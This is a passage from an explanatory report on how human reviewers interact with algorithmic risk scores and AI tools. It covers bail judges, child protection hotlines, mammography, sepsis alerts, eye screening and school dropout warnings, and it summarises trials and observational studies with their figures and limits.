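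The Douglas County trial's design made such effects harder to find. Chance determined which teams had the tool on which days, so a family reported again could move from one group to the other. If each report had an even chance of being scored, seven out of eight families with three reports would have been scored at least once. Any benefit would then spread to both groups and shrink the difference between them. Grimon and Mills avoided this by keeping each household in its original group. The Douglas County results therefore neither confirm nor contradict theirs on whether the tool protects children.

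Researchers from the Douglas County trial have since studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions of the scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This may be reasonable. A score of 15 out of 20 in Grimon and Mills's tool sounds alarming but meant only a 14 percent chance of foster care, so workers had much less reason to change their minds than with a score of 20.

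In Northampton County, by contrast, staff acted more on high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomized whether supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received risk scores across 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. The scores led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. They also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities.

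This is a second trial in which a score seems to have helped, but reports are a less convincing outcome than hospital records. They depend on who sees the child and decides to call, and removing a child from the home may reduce them directly. Foster care can also harm children and parents in ways that a count of reports leaves out.

### Investment advice with and without a banker

Investment advice is easier to automate than a bail decision because the customer can refuse it. A field experiment at a large European savings bank could therefore give some customers advice from an AI system alone. Others received advice from the system and a human banker, who had the final say (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025).

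Giving the banker the final say did not make the advice worse. That is a better result for human review than most laboratory experiments found, but it isn't evidence that the banker corrected many of the system's mistakes. Customers gained because they were more likely to follow advice when a banker had been involved, especially on riskier investments, and following the advice left them better off in this experiment.

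The researchers attribute the effect mainly to the emotional appeal of having a person involved. Customers did not seem to follow the advice because of a belief that the banker had improved it. This appeal is good for customers as long as the advice is sound, but if the system recommended bad investments and the banker failed to notice, it would lead more people to lose money. An evaluation of review in a bank should therefore measure both the quality of the advice and how many people take it, since a banker can change the outcome without improving the forecasts or the choice of investments.

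### Mammography with fewer human readings

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each examination for risk. Most examinations then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The radiologists could also see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas.

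The AI replaced the second reader for most women, but a radiologist still looked at every examination, and radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests. The number of readings fell by 44 percent, from 109,692 to 61,248.

Gommers and colleagues published the main results, on interval cancers, in *The Lancet* in 2026. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. The readers missed some of these cancers, while others grew after the examination.

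| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that halving most of the human effort did not make interval cancers much more common, but it doesn't establish that they became rarer.

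AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening would otherwise have found, and treating those earlier might help. Others might never have caused any illness, and finding them exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Both kinds raise sensitivity, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. Results from later screening rounds could help to tell them apart, since cancers that the AI only helped to find earlier should be missing from the next round.

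MASAI also used the AI's scores to decide how many radiologists read each examination and, at the same time, showed those radiologists the AI's findings. The extra cancers detected could come from assigning a second reader to the riskiest examinations, from the marks on the images, or from both. To find out whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI, a trial would have to leave some examinations to the AI alone. The obvious ones to start with are those with the lowest scores, but cancer is rare among them, so the trial would need a very large number of women to detect a small increase in missed cancers.

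## What overrides did in systems already in use

Courts and agencies sometimes unintentionally create conditions like those of a randomized trial, when a rota decides which judge hears a case or a software fault displays the wrong score. Researchers can then study reviewers doing their ordinary jobs over several years. The results conflict. Bail judges in one American city mostly made a risk tool's decisions worse, while child protection workers in Pennsylvania often decided well when the score they saw was wrong.

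### Bail judges compared at their own release rates

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override a risk tool for any reason. The figures here come from their 2023 working paper, which covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool separately scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for people with the highest arrest score, about 16 percent of cases. Judges released 54 percent of these people and detained 12 percent of those the tool would have released.

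A judge might override a tool only because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers did. Such an override reflects a difference in values and doesn't show whether the judge or the tool predicts better. Angelova and her co-authors therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared the judge's decisions with releasing the 80 percent who had the lowest scores. To estimate what detained people would have done if released, they extended trends across judges, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York, but separately for the defendants below each score.

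On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) than the tool alone would have at the same release rates, an increase of 15 percent. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better, and that 69 percent did worse than a lottery releasing the same share of people.

This study compares judges who had the tool's advice with the tool alone. An influential earlier simulation, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018), compared an algorithm with judges working alone and found that the algorithm could do substantially better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites studies that found a small reduction in jailing or none after courts adopted risk tools, although many people had expected a sharp one. This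 was largely because judges differed so much in how far they followed the tools' advice.

### How firm the estimates are

The table compares the judges' overall record with estimates for the tool alone and for releasing everyone.

| | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with the tool's advice | 83% | 15.9% |
| Tool's recommendations alone | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| Everyone released | 100% | 14.7% |

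In this city, following the tool's actual recommendations would have meant releasing slightly more people than the judges did, with less misconduct. The tool's advantage therefore doesn't depend on adjusting its threshold to match each judge.

The last row is harder to believe. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released 830, and 132 of those missed court or were arrested again. If releasing all 1,000 would have raised that number to only 147, then just 15 of the 170 people detained would have missed court or been arrested again. That is 9 percent, compared with 16 percent of the people released, even though the tool had recommended detaining more than two in five of the 170.

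The judges may have chosen this badly, but the 14.7 percent has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were two standard errors higher, 35 of the 170, or 21 percent, would have misbehaved, and the judges as a group would have done better than a lottery. The tool would still have done slightly better than the judges, even if its 13.8 percent were also raised by two standard errors, to 15.4 percent. The evidence that most judges did worse than the tool (90 percent, with a standard error of 6 percentage points) is therefore stronger than the evidence that most did worse than chance (69 percent, with a standard error of 14).

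Both findings depend on the near-random assignment of judges. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained person. In a more cautious analysis, the researchers extended each trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. Even then, at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

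The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. This makes it harder for them than for judges elsewhere to defend their decisions by citing aims other than predicting misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

### What the better judges attended to

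Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower under the stronger group than under the tool, and 3.5 points higher under the weaker group. The stronger group is larger than the 10 percent in the headline result because it includes every judge whose estimated probability of being worse than the tool was below 90 percent. The averages imply that the stronger group heard about a fifth of all cases.

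Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, for people with similar scores, and gave almost the same weight to the facts that the tool used. They differed in how they used other information:

- Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more likely to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.
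- At the same risk score, weaker judges set cash bail 9.9 percentage points more often. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with a victim.
- Some judges heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over their next four shifts, weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points, while stronger judges' rates barely changed.
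- In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

Much of the weaker judges' problem was inconsistency. The researchers built a model that imitated how these judges usually responded to the facts in the tool and the pretrial report. Their usual responses accounted for only about 1.0 of the 3.5 points by which they did worse than the tool. The other 2.5 came from decisions that departed from their usual pattern, so they would have done better by following it every time.

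Some of the stronger judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set for release, such as drug treatment or regular calls from a supervisor. These may make a defendant less likely to miss court, so a judge who orders them could reduce misconduct without being any better at choosing whom to release. The study doesn't separate the effect of these conditions from that of better prediction.

A court might want to let only its better judges override the tool. Judges who performed well in the first half of their cases tended to perform well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. But each judge had only about 610 cases on average, and the researchers considered most individual estimates too imprecise to show how well a particular judge performed.

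Judges' experience, sex, race, politics and legal training did not predict their performance either. Judges who had been police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this could be due to chance because the researchers tested eight characteristics. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would still appear statistically significant about a third of the time.

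### Why the Dane County trial points the other way

In the Dane County trial, relying on the risk score alone would have led to much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, and the data did not favour the score alone at any of the weights tested. The two studies' findings need not conflict, because they tested different tools in different places for different things.

A recommendation combines a ranking of defendants with a threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as Dane County's formula produced them, so a threshold that was too strict counted against the tool. Angelova and colleagues tested only the ranking. A hypothetical court with 1,000 defendants, 150 of whom would offend if released, shows how both results could be true in the same place.

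| | Released | Offended after release | Detained unnecessarily | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 830 | 133 | 153 | 286 |
| Tool with a strict threshold | 650 | 80 | 280 | 360 |
| Same tool at the judge's release rate | 830 | 113 | 133 | 246 |

Here the judge's decisions contain fewer errors than the tool's recommendations, but the judge ranks defendants less accurately than the tool. If the county released the same share of defendants as the judge but chose them by the tool's ranking, it could prevent 20 offences and 20 unnecessary detentions. The Dane County result therefore doesn't show that the judge was better than the score at identifying dangerous people.

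The studies also classify decisions differently. In Dane County, cash bail counted as the harsh decision whether or not the defendant could pay. In the mid-Atlantic city, anyone who paid bail and went home counted as released, and 37 percent of released defendants had financial conditions. A judge who unnecessarily required cash bail from someone who could pay it made an error by the first measure but not by the second. The city study also counted missed court dates, while the Dane County analysis described earlier counted new crimes.

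An earlier analysis of the Dane County experiment evaluated only one judge. In the city, a study of one judge could have produced either result, depending on which judge it included. The city study covers 62 judges, so it is better evidence about judges in general. But it assumes that a trend extends to people whom no judge released, and the Dane County method does not need that assumption.

### Wrong scores on a child protection hotline

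The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county investigates. Since August 2016, they have had scores from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The first version predicted whether officials would place a child in foster care within two years and whether someone would report the child again. Workers saw the higher of the two predictions as a score from 1 to 20. If the foster-care score reached 18, the screen labelled the report a mandatory investigation, and only a supervisor could waive it.

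For more than a year, a fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often a zero where a family had a record. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga and her co-authors later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions workers made.

Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they investigated in this range, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the workers chose well.

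The results for scores that were too high are weaker. Workers investigated 66 percent of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that should not have had the label. They therefore overrode 34 percent of all the labels and 43 percent of the wrong ones. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, these figures imply that workers also overrode about 32 percent of the right ones. They would then be about 1.35 times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one, far below the ratio of 4 needed to raise accuracy.

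That calculation treats the corrected score as the truth, which is unfair to the workers. A correct score of 19 means that the family's history resembles that of families whose children later entered foster care. The current report may still not warrant a visit, so some overrides of correct labels were probably sensible.

A worker who ignored the tool would also avoid following its errors, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone noticed a mistake. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, workers sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The displayed score seems to have had little influence in these cases. But the share of such reports investigated had risen from 58 percent before the tool's launch to 71 percent afterwards, with a sharp increase in the month of the launch.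 The tool may have changed what workers looked for in a family's file, or something else in the county may have changed at the same time.

The workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the allegation, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's correct records even when the tool had received zeros. They had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this experience may have mattered and ask whether workers hired later would do as well. Allegheny County's results are therefore good evidence that review helps when reviewers have independent access to the facts, but much weaker evidence that it helps when they see only the machine's summary.

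In a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalyzed the fault with regression methods. They found a slight tendency to follow wrong mandatory labels but concluded that workers overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. They also describe a 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues of clerical errors in Maryland sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low. Reviewers can thus be good at catching one kind of error and poor at the other, and which kind they catch may differ between a court and a hotline.

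### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool had decided alone. They assumed it would send every report scoring 15 or more for investigation. The table shows how workers' decisions differed from this rule between August 2016 and May 2018. Each figure is a share of all referred children in the group, and the 19.5 percent is calculated from the paper's totals.

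| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would investigate | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Workers declined, against the tool | −22.3% | −17.6% |
| Workers investigated, against the tool | +13.1% | +19.5% |
| Workers with the tool investigated | 61.8% | 52.8% |

The gap between the groups was 20 percentage points under the tool alone and 9 with the workers. Workers disagreed with the tool for more than a third of the children in each group, and some of their overrides widened the gap. In interviews, several workers said they did not base decisions on race but thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. Correcting for that would narrow the gap even if nobody intended it to.

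A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. If Black children in the county were more likely to need help, investigating the two groups at similar rates could leave some Black children in danger. If people report Black families more readily for trivial reasons, as some workers believed, the larger gap under the tool would mean sending investigators to homes that didn't need them. The investigation rates don't show which is true.

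The gap had been 11.3 points before the county introduced the tool, so the workers' decisions were already much less unequal than the tool's would have been. Cheng and colleagues caution that the later fall to 9 points may have had other causes.

The workers made the correct decision 46.5 percent of the time by the study's measure, compared with 51.0 percent for the tool alone. A decision to investigate counted as correct if officials removed the child from home within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. A decision not to investigate counted as correct if neither happened. The workers objected to judging decisions by these outcomes because a second report might come from a vindictive former partner, and because only the agency can remove a child, so an investigation itself makes removal more likely.

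The workers were also deciding whether to investigate, rather than predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict. One wanted to decline a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and a visit would have achieved nothing. Another recommended investigating a family with a score of 11 because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, a past truancy case and serious dental problems. The tool may well predict those outcomes better than the workers do, but that doesn't settle whether relying on it leads to better decisions about investigations.

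Overrides can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Among people with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city produced smaller racial gaps in release than the tool would have. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to do better on this measure.

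### The personal cost of disagreeing

How often people override a machine depends on what happens to them if they are wrong, as well as on what they believe. Kentucky's bail recommendations, described earlier, may be an example. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright estimates that lenient decisions increased by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, less than the 50 percent given earlier, and suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for judges. Another version of the paper suggests more specifically that the advice gives judges "reputational cover". If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed a lenient recommendation can point to it.

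This protection could improve decisions. A judge who detains low-risk people mainly for fear of bad press may release more of them if the blame for a mistake would be shared. But it would also protect a judge who followed a bad recommendation. If staff begin to agree with a tool more often, the agency can't tell from that alone whether they find its advice convincing or just safer to follow.

Allegheny County deliberately made disagreement harder by requiring a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label. Workers and supervisors still overrode about a third of these labels in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data. Cheng and colleagues report 21 percent for a different selection of cases. A rule like this may deter careless overrides, but it may also discourage a worker who is right and doesn't want an argument. The county's records don't show how many justified overrides the rule prevented,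 because nobody records objections that workers decide not to raise.

### Managers and doctors

Results are also mixed outside courts and child protection. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who overrode job test results more often ended up with worse hires. That is a reason to question managers who override unusually often. But the override rate is not a reliable measure of skill everywhere, since the stronger and weaker bail judges overrode the tool about equally often.

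Research on doctors who depart from medical guidelines shows a similar contrast. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors have a strong incentive to choose well for their own families, so some of these departures may reflect knowledge that the guidelines leave out.

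In retail studies, whether overrides appear to help can depend on how performance is measured. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that people who override automated pricing and stock systems can reduce overall performance. But they also describe a 2010 study by Van Donselaar and colleagues, in which store managers who changed automated orders took account of the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the software left out. A company that judged these managers only by the software's target would count some of their useful changes as mistakes.

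### Time and workload

The judges and the hotline workers reviewed cases differently. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the pretrial report before speaking to the defendant. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges typically asked no questions. In Allegheny County, a caseworker took the call, searched the family's records and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then read the whole report and made the final decision, and colleagues often discussed doubtful cases with each other.

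This difference may help explain why the hotline workers coped with wrong scores while most judges added errors, though the two studies also measured success differently. Caseload is a less likely explanation. The court's sample contains about 30 cases a day, in a court that never closed, and the county's about 37 reports a day. The judges' reviews were short mainly because of how the court organized them.

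Volume would matter more where a machine's output grows faster than the number of staff who check it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too much on automated advice. In the earlier example of selective referral, careful review of the 200 doubtful cases in 1,000 raised accuracy from 90 to 92.6 percent. If the machine decided 5,000 cases, 1,000 of them doubtful, and the office hired nobody, the same staff would have five times as many doubtful cases to review.

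If the staff still review 200 doubtful cases carefully, they correct 32 errors and introduce 6, which raises accuracy across all 5,000 cases from 90 to only 90.5 percent. If they skim all 1,000 doubtful cases, the share of errors they catch might fall from 40 to 15 percent, and the share of correct decisions they wrongly override might rise from 5 to 10 percent. They would then correct 60 errors and introduce 60, so review would no longer improve accuracy.

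## Why test scores can fail to predict results in use

To decide which cases its reviewers should check, an office needs to know how often the system will be wrong on the office's own cases. Usually it has only a test score that the developer or a researcher obtained on cases from elsewhere. The office may have fewer positive cases or messier data than were used in the test, and its staff may make little use of the predictions. Some test scores have nevertheless predicted results in use well.

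### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose a test flags 90 percent of positive cases (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of negative ones (its specificity). The table shows its results on 1,000 cases from two groups.

| | Half of cases are positive | 2 percent are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 16% |

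The test works equally well in both groups, but the second has 980 negative cases that could trigger false alarms and only 20 positive cases to detect. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds that a case is positive, multiplied by the ratio of the sensitivity to the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 9 here, so even odds become 9 to 1, while odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49.

AUC hides this problem because it does not depend on the proportion of positive cases. It also does not account for the threshold or how serious each kind of error is. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of medical prediction tools, therefore recommends also reporting the sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct at the thresholds hospitals would use.

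The base rate also affects whether review seems to help. Consider a test that correctly classifies 90 percent of positive cases and 90 percent of negative ones, with a reviewer who checks only the alarms. If half the cases are positive, review raises accuracy only when the reviewer dismisses false alarms at more than 9 times the rate of true ones. If 2 percent are positive, the reviewer needs to dismiss false alarms at only more than 0.18 times the rate of true ones. Dismissing every alarm unread would then raise accuracy from 90 to 98 percent, but miss everyone the test was meant to find.

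### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The AUC was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model generated alerts for 18 percent of hospitalizations, and about one alert in eight was correct. It missed 67 percent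 of the sepsis cases.

Even the correct alerts may have added little. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but doctors had given 660 of them antibiotics in time, so a warning was less useful for those patients. The other 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and that figure is a better guide than the AUC to what an alert adds to doctors' judgement.

Part of the gap between the two AUC figures came from using a stand-in for sepsis as the label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so including these orders can make a model more accurate without giving the doctor any new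 information.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A likely reason is that patients without sepsis in those hospitals are also very ill, so their test results look more like those of patients who have it. The higher rate of sepsis alone can't explain the worse results, because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate.

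In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the researchers found 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the model performed about as well as Epic had reported, or better. It outperformed the first version at every site. For the table, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

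| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon and the model had worked equally well, about half of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have had sepsis. The thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 percent of Michigan's cases.

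The burden on staff depends on what one counts, because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and one patient can set off many alerts. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts, unless they suppressed some. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when the researchers evaluated whole visits and 0.75 when they evaluated each prediction against the following four hours.

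The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the developer advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases. If the model gives no useful warning for them, catching 60 percent of the rest means catching only 42 percent of all cases.

According to Epic, 95 health care organizations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 still had the original. Neither validation study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

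### Photographs from busy clinics

Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Google developed a system that looks for it in photographs of the eye. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the system was 90 percent accurate in the laboratory and could give a result in ten minutes, while Thai patients sometimes waited ten weeks for one.

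For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used the system to screen for diabetic retinopathy. The system would not grade photographs below a certain quality, but the nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review in *Retinal Physician*, reports that quality checks in Thailand rejected 8 to 39 percent of images.

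An accuracy score normally covers only the photographs that a system grades. Suppose a system grades 800 of 1,000 patients and gets 95 percent of those, or 760, right. The 200 patients it did not grade still need another photograph or a trip to a specialist. A developer who tests the system on a collection of clear images will not encounter such cases.

Later results were much better. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases. Retina specialists, who reread every image as a safety measure, detected 84.8 percent, with almost the same specificity. If the specialists' reading had always replaced the system's, about seven more of every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease would have been missed. Referring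 every patient flagged by either the system or the specialists would have missed no more cases than the system alone, and perhaps fewer, but would have produced more false alarms.

The system has also remained accurate at a much larger scale in India, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had American eye specialists grade random samples of these patients' photographs, drawn about once a quarter. For severe disease, the system's sensitivity was 97.0 percent and its specificity 96.4 percent. It rated four severe cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral. Because only 3.7 percent of patients had severe disease, just half of the system's severe ratings were correct, despite these low error rates.

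These figures probably make the system look somewhat better than it is. Several of the researchers worked for Google, and they included only photographs on which three graders agreed, which excluded some of the hardest ones. The system could not grade 20.9 percent of the photographs, compared with 13.1 percent for the specialists, and about a third of those from patients over 60 were ungradable. The clinics referred patients whose photographs the system could not grade, so they were not missed, but they still needed another visit.

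Preparation may explain part of the success. The developers had trained the system partly on images from Indian hospitals, and clinic staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if none was good enough. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a different system used under harder conditions. Its developers had used hospital photographs of widened pupils, but field workers in India used it from house to house, with handheld cameras and no drops. It found 63 percent of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 30 percent of the eyes it flagged needed one.

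One product's success is also weak evidence of how well another will perform. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several systems for use in India and found sensitivities from 60 to 98 percent and specificities from 14 to 96 percent.

### What the user tells the machine

A language model that gives medical advice depends on what the user types, whereas the eye-screening system gets its evidence from a camera. A member of the public has no finished case description to give the model, and has to work out which symptoms matter, describe them, and decide which of the model's suggestions to believe. In the trial described earlier, doctors who could consult a language model scored lower than the model alone, and the public knows much less about medicine than doctors do.

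An invented example shows how much a good test score can shrink in use. A model names the right condition in 90 percent of complete descriptions. Of 100 users, 60 mention the essential facts, and the model gets 54 of these cases right. The other 40 leave something out, and the model gets 12 of those right, for a total of 66. If it also lists other possibilities, and a third of those 66 users choose a wrong one, only 44 of the 100 end up with the right answer.

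Both losses occur outside the model, so testing it on more written cases would not reveal them. Researchers can get closer to real use by having actors play patients, but real patients have no script and may not know that a symptom is worth mentioning. Google Research tested its conversational medical system, AMIE, with actors and then began studying it in real care with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

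### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A system can also predict accurately in use but do little good. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated how likely each middle-school pupil was to finish high school on time, and labelled pupils low, moderate or high risk. The department wanted to direct counselling, tutoring and other help to those who needed it most.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the system's predictions of on-time graduation for about 215,000 pupils. The AUC was 0.80, a little below the 0.86 estimated in earlier work. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those at moderate risk and just under 70 percent of those at high risk. The system ranked pupils fairly well, but most of those labelled high-risk still graduated on time.

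To test whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils were nearly identical, but schools were supposed to give priority to those labelled high risk. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95 percent interval −2.0 to 11.6). The effect could be zero, but a gain of five points would be substantial, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study is too imprecise to show that the warnings failed. It also provides little evidence about pupils far from the cut-off, who might have gained more or less.

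Perdomo and his co-authors describe a federal trial that randomly assigned early warning systems to about half of 73 schools. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the researchers found no effect on other outcomes, such as suspensions or low grades. Many of the schools had trouble putting the systems into practice.

One reason is that a school cannot tell from a risk score alone what to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that Wisconsin gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of what the schools did. A counsellor who learns that a pupil is at high risk still has to find out whether the cause is illness, bullying or failing maths, and then needs a way to help.

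As in probation, the people at highest risk may not be those who would benefit most from help. Suppose a school has ten tutoring places. Ten pupils have a 60 percent risk of dropping out, mostly because of trouble at home, and tutoring would lower it to 58 percent. Ten others have a 30 percent risk because they are failing maths, and tutoring would lower it to 15 percent. Tutoring the first ten would prevent 0.2 dropouts on average, while tutoring the others would prevent 1.5. To choose the right pupils, the school would need estimates of how much tutoring changes each pupil's risk, and better predictions of who will drop out would not provide them.

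The AUC also hid a problem with how the system ranked pupils. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80 percent, the system predicted about a 35 percent chance of graduating for White pupils and about 60 percent for others. A school that followed the ranking would have helped White pupils before others who were just as likely to drop out.

Perdomo and colleagues propose directing help to whole schools and districts rather than to individual pupils. Five schools accounted for a tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts, and within a school, facts about individual pupils added little to the prediction of who would drop out. They argue that this approach would have raised graduation at least as much as targeting pupils by their individual scores, without requiring 40 facts about every child. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it would also be "much more actionable". The argument depends on how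 segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and the researchers warn against applying it to places like New York City.

### Predictions that change what happens

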